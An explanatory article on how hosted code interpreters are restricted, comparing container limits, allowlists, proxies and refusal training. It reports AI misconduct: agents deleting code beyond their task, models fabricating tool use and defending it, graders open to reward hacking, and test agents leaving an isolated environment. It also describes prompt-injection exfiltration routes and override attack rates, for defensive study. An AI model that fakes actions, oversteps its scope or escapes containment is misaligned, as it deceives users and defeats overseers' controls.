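# Restrictions on what hosted code interpreters may run, and how far fine-tuning can enforce them

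## What a hosted code interpreter is and where a restriction can sit

A hosted code interpreter is a tool that lets a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code and run it on its provider's machines. The provider is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People use the tool to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts, convert files and solve mathematical problems. The code runs in a container, an isolated, temporary computer environment with its own files and memory.

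Since any user can ask the model to run a program, providers restrict what may run by limiting what the container can do and by training the model to decline certain requests. A container limit applies regardless of what the model outputs, but a trained refusal is a learned tendency that can fail when a user rewords the request. Providers therefore need to know which rules training can enforce and which need a limit in the container.

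### The loop between model and container

A language model produces text and cannot run a program by itself. It can have one run for it through tool use, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. A separate program, the orchestrator, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, the text the model reads before it produces more. Code execution is tool use in which the tool is an interpreter for a programming language such as Python.

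In *From model to agent*, Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain how OpenAI runs this loop for application developers, the customers who build products on its model. For example, a user might upload a sales spreadsheet and ask which products are selling less than last quarter.

1. OpenAI's service assembles the context from the instructions, the earlier conversation, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's question.
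2. The model either answers directly or decides to use a tool. In the second case it writes code and emits that code as a tool call.
3. The service forwards the code to the container, which runs it.
4. The output (a printed table, say, or an error message) goes back to the service, which puts it into the context of the next request to the model.
5. The model reads the output and then emits another call or writes its final answer. The loop ends when a reply contains no further call.

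Errors are a normal part of this process. In Latent Space's July 2023 podcast *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, the software developer Simon Willison described watching the model hit an error, rewrite its code and try again, sometimes four or five times before it reached the right solution. The model also does not always receive the full output of its commands. It sets a cap on the output of each command, and OpenAI's service cuts the middle out of anything longer, leaving only the beginning and the end.

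Anthropic runs much the same loop for its model Claude. Claude writes Python into a file and runs it with a command in Bash, the usual command language on Linux. Anthropic's service executes every command on Anthropic's side. Each request gets a new container unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one. OpenAI's containers are also temporary. According to *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's guide for developers, a container expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then discards its data.

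Code has no effect until the third step of this loop. Any instructions or training a provider uses before that step work only by changing the text the model emits.

### From a Python notebook to a general-purpose computer

OpenAI announced the feature as Code Interpreter on 23 March 2023 and released it to paying ChatGPT subscribers between 6 and 8 July, according to Latent Space's write-up at the time. The model wrote Python in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which pieces of code alternate with their results. More than 330 software libraries came preinstalled, users could upload up to 100 MB, and a firewall separated the machine from the internet and from other users. Latent Space described the release as two new things, a sandbox (an isolated environment) and a model with better coding habits, including a sense of when to stop and ask the user. The two kinds of restriction correspond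 to these parts, with one sitting in the sandbox and the other in the model.

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a comparable container in which Claude creates and edits spreadsheets, slide decks and PDFs. Willison's *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* (2025) describes it as the same kind of tool "under a very confusing name". Google offers code execution through its Gemini API (Real Python, *OpenAI Code Interpreter*), and by April 2026 Willison had also found a Python container in Meta's chatbot.

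The larger change was that the containers could run more kinds of code. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (January 2026), Willison reported that ChatGPT could run Bash commands directly. It could also run JavaScript, and he got it to run small test programs in Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++. He found no OpenAI documentation of these abilities and worked them out by experiment, on a free account as well as a paid one.

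For application developers, OpenAI's Code Interpreter tool still ran only Python in March 2026, according to Xu and colleagues, and a newer shell tool ran commands and programs in other languages. The older developer version, described in OpenAI's *Assistants Code Interpreter*, also ran only Python and was due to shut down on 26 August 2026. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) found that by the end of that month the container for ChatGPT's paid "Work" mode could reach the internet, but the container for ordinary chat could not.

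Restrictions in 2023 therefore applied to an interpreter that could do little more than run calculations and access files, whereas the containers of 2026 are closer to a rented computer. Willison observes in his January article that an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) with access to Bash can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands.

### Four places for a restriction

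A provider can put a rule about code in the system prompt, in the model's trained behaviour, in a classifier or in the environment.

| Place | Who sets it | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: instructions placed before the conversation | The provider or the application developer | The text the model reads | Before and while the model writes code |
| Trained behaviour: the model's learned tendency to decline | The provider | The text the model emits | While the model writes |
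| Classifier: a separate model that flags or blocks | Usually the provider | Requests, code or outputs, as text | Before or after the code runs |
| Environment: the container, its network and its tools | The provider, with some settings open to the developer | The operations of the running program | While the code runs |

Some rules limit the use of resources such as memory, disk space and processor time. Others govern which files a program may read or change, whether it may contact other machines, and which languages and software packages are available. The rest forbid harmful purposes, such as writing malware.

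Trained behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards to change what it does. To train refusals, a provider supplies example requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards the model for declining. The model then extends the pattern to new requests.

Training also affects what a model attempts, so a missing ability can look like a prohibition. Xu and colleagues state that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onwards have been trained to propose shell commands. An earlier model might fail to use the shell tool even if no rule forbids it. A limit on languages may also be weaker than it looks. Willison points out that before ChatGPT accepted Bash directly, its Python programs could already start shell commands, so "Python only" restricted the tool's direct input but not the languages the container could run.

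A rule in the system prompt is easy to write, but the model may not follow it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that handle files and counts the model as a cause in 168 of them. In 50 cases the model went beyond the scope of its task. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. The paper concludes that instructions in ordinary language cannot reliably prevent such mistakes. These counts do not give a failure rate, because people file reports when something has gone wrong, and damage to a user's own project is more serious than damage inside a disposable container. But the paper also observes that an instruction can drop out of the context when the context fills up, which applies to any long session, and even a better model cannot follow an instruction that has dropped out.

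A classifier checks the same material from outside the conversation. Ordinary software can do a similar check. Willison described an early example in 2024. Open Interpreter, an open-source counterpart to ChatGPT's code interpreter, runs code on the user's own computer, and it had an experimental mode that scanned generated code with a pattern-matching program called semgrep before running it. Willison doubted that approach and thought a sandbox would be much more robust, though he conceded that sandboxing Python remained a hard problem.

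An environment limit is a restriction that the container, its network or its tools enforce regardless of what the model decides. Enforcing it requires no judgement about the text. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes the sandbox as a boundary on what an agent can read, write and modify. The review adds that a container without dangerous options or irrelevant files gives the model less to reason about and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

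### A rule about an effect and a rule about a purpose

Two examples show how these places differ. The rule "code must not use up the container's memory" concerns an effect, which a machine can measure. But whether a request to encrypt every file in a folder is acceptable depends on its purpose.

An application developer who wants the memory rule can write it into the system prompt. The sample request in OpenAI's guide has a line of instructions, which tells the model to act as a mathematics tutor and run code for its answers, and a separate setting that gives the container 4 GB of memory. The developer could add a sentence to the instructions asking the model to load large files in pieces. That would help with a careful model, which can check a file's size before opening it, but it would not guarantee that the code stays within the memory limit, because memory use depends on the data as much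 as on the code. A line of Python that loads a table of two million rows and ten columns, at eight bytes per number, uses 160 MB. The same line uses 1.6 GB if the table has 20 million rows. In OpenAI's default container, which has 1 GB, the code would load the first table and fail on the second.

Fine-tuning has the same problem. A provider could train the model on examples in which it declines or rewrites code that uses a lot of memory, and the model would learn what such code tends to look like. It would then probably refuse some large but harmless jobs because they resemble the examples, and run other programs whose high memory use isn't apparent from their text. Refusal is also a poor remedy here, because the user with the large table has done nothing wrong and wants the table processed.

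A classifier would catch obvious cases, such as a program that explicitly reserves hundreds of gigabytes. In other cases it would have to estimate memory use, as the model does, but with less information, since it may receive the code without the file. In general, the reliable way to find out how much memory a program needs is to run it.

The container enforces a memory limit. OpenAI offers containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB, and the chosen limit applies for the container's whole life. When a program asks for more memory than is available, the operating system will typically refuse the request or stop the program. The model receives the failure like any other output and can try again with smaller pieces. The limit works without anyone having to predict what a program will do. It applies equally to wasteful programs and large, legitimate ones, but the developer can pay for more memory. Real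 Python gives the price of a session as $0.03 with 1 GB and $1.92 with 64 GB. A line in the system prompt is still useful for avoiding crashes, and its failure does little harm because the container enforces the limit anyway.

None of this applies to the encryption request. A person who wants a protected backup and a criminal who wants to lock a victim's files and demand a ransom may need the same program. The two cases differ in who owns the files, whether the owner agreed, and who keeps the key. The request is therefore dual-use, meaning its code serves a harmless or a harmful purpose equally well. The disk operations are identical, so no limit on memory or files can separate the two cases. If a provider removed every encryption library from the container, it would stop the backup but not the extortion, because the user can copy the finished code out of the conversation and run it on another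 machine.

To enforce a rule about purpose, the provider therefore has to rely on the parts of the system that process language. The system prompt can describe who the users are and what they are there to do, training can make the model tend to decline requests that mention a victim, and a classifier can look for the same signs. All three depend on what the user writes, and most people who want a backup give no reason.

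### Why a refusal does not reveal its source

When a model says it cannot do something in its container, the reply alone doesn't show whether the container lacks the ability, the system prompt forbids the action, or training has made the model reluctant. The model may also be wrong about its own situation. *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a user report from May 2023, soon after the feature appeared, describes ChatGPT listing rules about its interpreter, several of which did not hold in practice.

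The person who reported these failures took them as weaknesses in OpenAI's security. A commenter who claims to have helped build the feature replied that people had misunderstood where the sandbox's intended boundaries lay: "They're not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model." The commenter said the interpreter existed to run users' code and held nothing private, and that a user who could look around in it was like any customer renting a machine from a cloud company. The commenter's identity is unverified, so this is only a plausible inside account.

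The commenter then divided the behaviour that the author had read as security into several kinds. Many of the model's refusals were unwanted, and the team was trying to make the model more flexible. The model's beliefs about where it could read and write were meant to guide it and discourage it from messing up the machine. Some other limits, like the memory rule, kept users from accidentally jamming their own machine. Only the remaining limits protected other people, and the commenter gave the sandbox's lack of internet access as an example. The commenter also mentioned external controls on resource use that users could not see.

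On this account, a refusal in 2023 could be a defect, housekeeping advice or a real protection, and users couldn't tell which from the wording. The rules of OpenAI's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, are firmer evidence for the commenter's central claim about where the boundary lies. Willison quoted them in November 2024. OpenAI excludes code execution inside the Python sandbox from the bounty because it is "an intended product feature", and asks anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox to supply evidence.

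Another participant in the discussion thought the arrangement sensible. In this participant's view, OpenAI assumed that the user would gain full control of the machine and gave the model rules only to discourage most people from using too many resources. Such rules can serve their purpose even if they sometimes fail. The argument is sound for memory and disk space, which the container and whatever surrounds it still limit when the rules fail, but not for harmful purposes, for which the container has no equivalent limit.

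Another objection on the same page is that the rules may have been hallucinations, meaning statements the model generated without a basis in its prompt. A language model can reproduce text from its context, but it will often produce a plausible answer when a user asks about anything else, and nobody in the discussion had seen the system prompt. The author acknowledged never having accessed it and expected at least a third of the recited constraints to be hallucinations. However, the author also observed that the model repeated its rules reliably when asked, and the commenter remarked that some of the beliefs about files were there on purpose. The list probably mixed real instructions with invented ones. Users could not separate the two by asking the model, since the answer would come from the same source as the list.

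### Whether models still misdescribe their tools

ChatGPT in 2023 denied abilities that it had. Models also claim abilities they lack. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines this error using 11,429 Python-related conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A language model flagged 754 conversations as candidates, which the researchers annotated by hand. In 450 of these, a user's prompt presupposed something the assistant could not do, such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier session. The researchers could be sure of this because the chat service's source code is public and shows that the service passes no tools to the model.

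The assistant refused explicitly in only a minority of the 450 conversations. In others it gave a qualified answer or wrote as though it had done what the user asked. Among the most frequent misconceptions, explicit refusals were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake. Code execution fits this pattern well, since a model can write out a believable program result without running the program.

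The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and providers have since replaced the models they document. O'Brien and colleagues also quote a technical report on a later model, OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The report found that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defended the fabrications when users challenged it. In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, about a tool for downloading files into its container, and told it not to search for the answer. It described the tool correctly, as he confirmed by trying it out. This is weak evidence of a general improvement because it is a single answer about one tool.

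Answers of both kinds should persist because providers give a model short descriptions of its tools, which leave out many details. The one Willison found in Meta's chatbot, for example, describes running Python 3.9 code in a remote sandbox. A model can repeat such a description accurately, but for anything the description omits, the model has only its training data, and the containers change faster than that data. ChatGPT's ability to install extra software packages, which Willison documented in January 2026, no longer seemed to work when he tried it again in August.

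O'Brien and colleagues conclude that providers should tell users what a tool can do through some channel other than the conversation. ChatGPT's activity log is a partial example, showing the commands that ran and their output. The model can claim in its answer to have run a command, as Willison notes, but it cannot fake the log entries. When a request is refused, an error message in the log points to the container or its tools as the cause. If the log shows no attempt, the container did not stop anything, and the user still cannot tell whether the refusal came from the system prompt, training, or a rule the model made up.

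## Limits built into the container and its tools

An error from the container in a session log means that the operating system, the network or a tool stopped an operation that a program tried. Providers set such limits by isolating the container from the host machine, withholding administrator rights, capping memory and running time, deleting containers after a period of inactivity, and blocking or filtering internet access.

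### Isolation, permissions and caps

The host, the physical machine that runs a container, usually runs containers for many customers. Programs on Linux request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in it could reach the host or another customer's container. To reduce this risk, a provider can run each container in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, or put protective software between the program and the host's kernel.

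OpenAI describes the container of its Code Interpreter tool as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". The blogger pncnmnp found strong evidence that ChatGPT also uses gVisor, an open-source program that handles most kernel requests itself instead of passing them to the host. The container's start-up log contained a series of joke messages that gVisor prints. Both descriptions can be true because gVisor can run inside a virtual machine.

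OpenAI's bug bounty rules follow this boundary by excluding code that runs inside the sandbox. To show an escape, a researcher must submit the output of a command that identifies the operating system. *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* (Willison, 2024) quotes that command's output inside the sandbox, which shows a Linux kernel dated January 2016. A list of running programs would also show a single user, named "sandbox". A program under gVisor sees whatever version gVisor reports, so the old date doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has failed to update its machines.

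Inside the container, the model's code has the rights of an ordinary user. According to OpenAI's guide *Shell*, commands in the company's hosted shell tool do not run with sudo, the Linux command that grants administrator rights. An ordinary user can create files and start programs, including a small web server for use within the container, but normally cannot replace system files or change network settings.

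Caps on memory, processors and time rely on measuring what a program uses. OpenAI's newer hosted sandboxes, for developers who build agents, come in three sizes, from one virtual processor with 1 GB of memory to four with 16 GB. An older Google Cloud page, *Execute code with the Gemini API*, gives a maximum run time of 30 seconds, after which Google's service stops the code. A clock outside the program can stop it whether or not it would ever finish. Reading the code can't always reveal which programs would run forever, because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no procedure can determine this for every program.

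Expiry limits how long a program's effects last. OpenAI's Code Interpreter containers expire after 20 minutes without an operation, such as adding or deleting a file. An expired container cannot be reactivated, so the user has to create a new one and upload the files again. In the newer sandboxes, automatic keep-alive signals hold the container open between a user's messages, and OpenAI may delete it after an hour without either signals or activity. Expiry removes abandoned programs and damaged files, but it does not determine what the provider keeps in its own records. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lists the tool as ineligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not store a customer's data after answering the request.

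ChatGPT's Work mode gives up some of the isolation between sessions for convenience. Ordinary chat starts each conversation with fresh storage, but Willison found in August 2026 that all his Work sessions shared the same storage, which held 171 folders from those sessions. When a file was changed in one session, the change appeared immediately in the others. A damaged or malicious file can therefore outlast the session that produced it. Running programs stayed separate, so a web server started in one session could not be reached from another.

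### The network allowlist and placeholder credentials

A container's internet connection matters most when the model works with private data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, warns of "a nasty security hole" in any system that gives a language model private data, exposes it to untrusted content and lets it communicate with the outside. For example, an assistant analysing a company's customer list might read a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions to send the list to the attacker's server. This attack is called prompt injection. If the container has no outbound connection, its code cannot send the list even when the model follows the instructions.

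OpenAI's hosted shell has no outbound connection by default, and opening one takes two steps. First, an administrator of the developer's organisation enters the permitted domains in OpenAI's dashboard. These could include domains such as pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, which supply Python packages, and github.com, where programmers share code. Then the developer's request to OpenAI's service must name the domains needed for that particular task.

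- If a request names no domains, the container stays closed.
- If a request names pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, the container can reach those two and nothing else. GitHub stays out of reach although the organisation permits it.
- If a request names pypi.org and example.com, the whole request fails, because example.com is not on the organisation's list.

The service grants a request only if every domain on the request's list is also on the organisation's list. If any domain is not, the service rejects the whole request instead of allowing the domains that are on both lists, so the developer learns of the mistake at once. The model sets neither list, so a prompt injection can change the code that the model writes but not the lists that the code runs under.

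OpenAI allows outbound network access by default in the newer sandboxes, but not in the hosted shell. Developers can disable access, restrict it to a list of hosts, or reuse a saved template with a stricter policy. The list must contain between 1 and 100 host names without wildcards, and every subdomain needs its own entry, as does every site to which a permitted site redirects. A request can tighten a template's network policy but not loosen it. These controls are therefore as strict as the hosted shell's, but a developer who forgets to set them leaves the sandbox open.

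An allowlist restricts which domains code can connect to, but it does not control what data those connections carry. OpenAI tells developers to permit only domains that attackers cannot use to receive stolen data, and to take care with services that forward requests to other services. That advice is hard to follow because each entry in the list covers a whole domain rather than one account. One of OpenAI's sample requests permits github.com, where anyone can open an account and store files. OpenAI also recommends reviewing each session's commands and output and recording which machines the code contacted.

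Some permitted services require a secret key. OpenAI lets code use such a key without giving it to the model or the container. The developer registers the key with OpenAI under a name and ties it to one domain. The model receives only a placeholder, such as $API_KEY, which it writes into its code. When the code contacts the approved domain, a separate program replaces the placeholder with the real key. If a prompt injection makes the model send the key to another domain, the attacker receives only the placeholder.

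This protects the key from theft but not from misuse. If the key for a company's database permits deletion, a model can still mistakenly delete records at the approved domain, so a developer should register a read-only key where that is enough. A short-lived key is another safeguard. OpenAI's Codex Cloud, a hosted environment for programming tasks, accepts credentials that expire automatically, according to Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*.

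### ChatGPT's package proxy and download rule

In January 2026 the container in ordinary ChatGPT conversations could install software packages although it had no general internet access. Willison learned how by having ChatGPT explore its own environment and write a report. Settings in the container directed pip and npm, the standard Python and JavaScript installers, to a proxy server inside OpenAI, which supplied packages from the public registries. Other settings listed registries for languages such as Go and Rust, and one listed the network mode as packages only. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, reports that all other web requests from users' code failed.

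A proxy can be more restrictive than a list of allowed domains, because the provider runs the only server the container can reach and can decide what that server supplies. But the packages are third-party code that, once installed, runs with the same rights as the model's own code, so the provider still needs the isolation and the closed network.

ChatGPT also had a tool for downloading files from the web into the container. It accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for instance because the user had typed them or a search had returned them. This rule guards against theft through the address itself, since a program can append text to a web address and the site's owner can read that text in the server's records. In the customer list example, the hidden instructions could ask for a download from an address that ends in the customers' names. If the tool sent that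 request, the request alone would reveal the names. The tool would reject the address, however, because the model would have just composed it and it would not have appeared in the conversation before.

Willison asked ChatGPT to build an address of this kind, and the download tool rejected it. A separate browsing tool accepted a short constructed address, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier text from the conversation. He judged the arrangement safe but wondered whether it would withstand a more aggressive attempt by an experienced security researcher. His doubt is reasonable because his test was brief and the two tools applied different checks, and an attacker needs only one tool that lets the data out.

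Files can also enter the container despite the network block. In *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, Willison described in July 2024 a customised version of ChatGPT that obtained Python packages through a different feature, which saved them to the disk that the container used. The network block still worked, but it covered only connections that code in the container tried to open.

### Wider access in 2026

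By the end of August 2026, ordinary chat seemed to have lost the ability to install packages, while Work mode had internet access. Work mode users can set a list of permitted domains, but Willison found that the default appears to allow all domains. For schools and universities, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Work. A More Capable ChatGPT for Education* states that administrators' settings control Work's network access in the cloud.

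Anthropic gives the container in Claude's app limited internet access. Since September 2025, the container has been able to install Python and JavaScript packages and copy projects from GitHub, but its allowlist contains little else. The tool Anthropic sells to application developers has no internet access. The table compares this tool with OpenAI's two services and the tool described in Google Cloud's *Code execution*.

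| Interpreter for developers | Software available to the code | Network, memory and time |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted shell (OpenAI) | Six preinstalled languages, and packages from permitted domains | Network closed by default, with a two-level allowlist |
| Newer sandboxes (OpenAI) | Python, system and JavaScript packages of the developer's choice | Network open by default; 1, 4 or 16 GB of memory |
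| Code execution (Anthropic) | Preinstalled libraries only | No internet access |
| Code execution (Google Cloud) | A fixed set of libraries, to which users cannot add | 30 seconds per run and no reading or writing of files, in the older guide for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

A fixed set of libraries makes the container predictable, but a biologist who needs a specialised package outside that set cannot use the container for that work. Willison considers internet access by far the most exciting feature of ChatGPT Work, since the model can fetch a project, install its dependencies and run it against live websites. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to loosen limits on internet access, which protect private data and outsiders more than any other limit does.

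### Blocking a command and blocking an effect

OpenAI's shell guide advises developers to apply allowlists or denylists where possible. A command denylist names programs that the system should not run, such as `rm`, which deletes files on Linux. Blocking `rm` does little to prevent deletion, because Python can also delete files, as well as start other programs and open network connections, using its standard library. So can Ruby, PHP, Java and Go, all of which OpenAI preinstalls in the hosted shell. A longer denylist does not solve the problem, because there is no limit to the number of different programs that can be written to delete a file.

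Memory caps and closed networks restrict every program, whatever its language, because all code in the container gets its memory from the kernel and sends its traffic through the container's network connection. A few lines of Python can replace a download command that the provider has removed, but no program can download anything once the provider closes the connection. Similarly, if the container holds only a read-only copy of a file, no program there can delete the original.

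Removing a command may still help prevent some accidents, since a model that cannot find the usual tool may stop and reconsider. It also leaves less software in the container that could have a security flaw. Checking the input works well for a tool with a narrow purpose. ChatGPT's download tool only saves a file from a given web address to a given location, so a check on the address covers every use of the tool. A shell accepts any program, and no comparable check covers everything a program might do.

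### Testing the containers

A provider's documentation describes the intended restrictions, but a configuration mistake can leave a gap. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) tests for such gaps from the inside with 51 small Python programs. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and files. Seventeen test whether code can change files or their permissions. Eight try to communicate with the outside, such as by email or cloud upload, and seven test dangerous operations such as filling the disk, gaining administrator rights or shutting the machine down.

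The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff has many of the same limits as commercial code interpreters, though it is not one itself. Each piece of untrusted code runs in its own container under gVisor, as an ordinary user, with a closed network, capped resources and read-only copies of the data.

All eight attempts at outside communication failed on Dyff, and the researchers recorded all seven dangerous operations as denied. When they ran the tests directly on a research laptop, every communication attempt and the attempts to force a shutdown succeeded. The test programs were the same, so the difference came from the environment. This is good evidence that a well-configured container blocks such actions without relying on a model's judgement.

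The tests for exposed information had worse results. Code in the container could read its environment variables, the named settings that a system passes to its programs, and these included keys and internet addresses. The finding prompted a review of whether the container needed them. OpenAI's placeholder credentials address the same weakness, and its guide to the newer sandboxes warns that the model's code can read ordinary environment variables. The researchers considered most of the other exposed details, such as the type of processor, to be confined to the container and of little help in escaping from it.

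For the riskiest operations, Rabin and colleagues checked only whether the conditions for them existed, such as permission to write to a folder. They acknowledge that these checks indicate a risk but don't show what would happen if the operations were run. The suite also covers only Python and one installation of one platform. More importantly, it tests known operations and does not search for undiscovered flaws in gVisor or the kernel, so a perfect score would not prove that escape is impossible.

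While preparing the suite, the researchers also asked three versions of Code Llama, a small language model for programming, to write test programs for the same malicious actions. Only 16.47% of the outputs were valid code at first, and 40.13% were valid after the researchers removed the surrounding explanations. But the models produced at least one valid program for every action, even though one version had been trained for safer use. Most of the programs needed repairs before they could run. Code Llama is far weaker than the models of 2026, but the result supports Dyff's starting assumption that all code from outside is potentially malicious.

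Commercial services have also had gaps. Rabin and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues, which found that files from one session in OpenAI's sandbox were accessible in another. Rabin and colleagues also describe a flaw in Composer, a Google Cloud service, that would have let an attacker publish a malicious package and have Google's service install it on customers' machines. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

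### Harmful code that breaks no limit

Even perfect isolation would not stop the requested program from encrypting every file in a folder. Suppose a user uploads 200 documents of 1 MB each. The program needs no administrator rights, because the files belong to the container's ordinary user, and it needs no network connection. It can process one document at a time in a few megabytes of memory and will probably finish within seconds. It therefore stays within all of the container's limits, even if the user plans to use it for ransom rather than to encrypt a backup.

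The limits do prevent harm that depends on something the container blocks. For example, a program that floods a website with requests cannot reach the site from a container that blocks outgoing traffic. SandboxEval's test of such a program failed on Dyff for this reason. But the block also stops someone who wants to test how much traffic their own site can handle, and both they and an attacker can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

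Opening the network removes this protection. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the proxy blocks a connection to a stranger's server even if the model writes the program. Under Work mode's apparent default, the connection goes through, and a domain list does not stop a user who can choose the domains. The traffic does not show whether the site's owner has agreed to the test. Whether the program runs then depends mainly on the model's training to decline such requests and on any classifiers the provider has added.

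## How a model is trained to refuse kinds of code

The easiest way to make a model refuse harmful code is to put a rule in the system prompt. A provider or an application developer can add or delete a sentence such as "do not write code that attacks other people's machines" in a minute, while changing the model's trained behaviour takes new data, another round of training and new tests. But a rule in the system prompt also depends on fine-tuning, because the system prompt, the user's message and the output of tools all reach the model as text, and the model must have learned that some of this text takes priority over the rest.

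### Ranking instructions

Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. It determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes it from instruction following, the ability to carry out an instruction at all. In OpenAI's version, the company's system message comes first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages and finally the output of tools.

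Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define the hierarchy as a gradual narrowing of the responses that the model may give:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

*B*₀ is the set of all possible responses. *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that obey the instructions at level *i*, counting from the top, and *B*ᵢ is the set of responses that remain after applying that level.

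Suppose a developer forbids code that loads a whole file into memory, and a user asks for a chart of a large sales table. The model can satisfy both by reading the file in pieces, so it should do that and draw the chart. If the user insists on loading the whole file at once, the model can't satisfy both and should ignore that demand. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), the model should reject only the conflicting part of a message and help with the rest, so here it should still draw the chart.

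Models learn the instruction hierarchy from examples in which instructions conflict. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* used a Claude model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. To earn a reward, the model being trained had to work out how the instructions related to each other.

Guo and colleagues generate the conflicts during training. Each task consists of a high-priority rule, a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the rule. The rules are deliberately easy to follow, such as a requirement to include a particular word or to answer in a given data format, so a wrong answer shows that the model failed to rank the instructions rather than lacked the skill to follow them.

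An attacker model without safety training fills the blank with a message meant to make the model in training break the rule. It tests drafts on the current version of that model and revises them. The model in training then answers the final message several times, the Python program scores the answers, and training makes the answers that follow the rule more likely. The researchers chose a program over a language-model grader because a model can learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking.

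With this training, the small model GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-priority rule in 94.1% of cases on average over 16 tests, up from 84.1%. With a written safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini to 0.7% for the newly trained version. The training modestly reduced performance in other areas. For example, the share of its chat answers that graders preferred to those of OpenAI's older model o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

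Such training can still miss whole types of conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's goal from the constraints on how to carry it out, and reports that the published training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, such as a system prompt that sets one task and a user who asks for another. Adding examples of such conflicts improved two open models on realistic tasks that the training had not covered.

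### How often users override a system-prompt rule

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, measured how well models followed rules in their system prompts. Each test set a rule, such as keeping a secret key confidential, and then gave the model an input designed to make it break the rule. A separate model judged the response. Between 26% and 41% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

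This range needs some caution because some of the inputs imitated users, while others imitated text from third parties, such as a job applicant's CV with a hidden instruction. The paper also gives inconsistent figures, with a lowest average of 17.1% in one place and a range of 13% to 47% in another. On any of these figures, developers in 2024 could not rely on the system prompt to stop a determined user, as Bhatt and colleagues warned. Three months later, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, reported failure rates of 22% and 19% for the largest and smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models.

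In 2026, Guo and colleagues ran CyberSecEval 2 on GPT-5-Mini, which resisted 88% of the attacks before the hierarchy training and 91% after it. Both results are clearly better than those from 2024, but the comparison is rough because the tests had been public for almost two years and consist of fixed, single messages.

People who can adapt their attacks do better. Guo and colleagues hired 127 workers to try to make models break the rules, and usually offered $510 for each combination of model and rule, split among the workers who succeeded. The workers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini and in 11.7% against the trained version. Adding a second model that checked each response for violations lowered the rate to 7.1%. A model that rarely fails on a single message still offers limited protection if a user can keep trying. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained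 version worked, but workers made 52 attempts per task on average.

The highest score is for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety training and tests, gives 99.99% robustness against users who try to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI measured this with automated attacks from GPT-Red, the same line of work it used to train the model, so the figure probably overstates resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Astra against prompt injection and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

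Wording a rule better can partly compensate for weak training, but it adds much less once the training is good. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) lists increasingly precise instructions for strengthening a rule. The vaguest only tell the model to respect the hierarchy, while the most detailed also tell it to ask for clarification or state the limitation when it cannot resolve a conflict. Guo and colleagues tested several additions, including a reminder of the hierarchy in the system prompt and a repetition of the rule after the user's message. Repeating the rule made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the version with hierarchy training, the additions helped little, and some made it less robust.

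### From a written policy to a refusal

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse without any rule in the prompt. One example is codex-1, the model OpenAI released in May 2025 for its programming agent Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how the company taught it to refuse to write malware.

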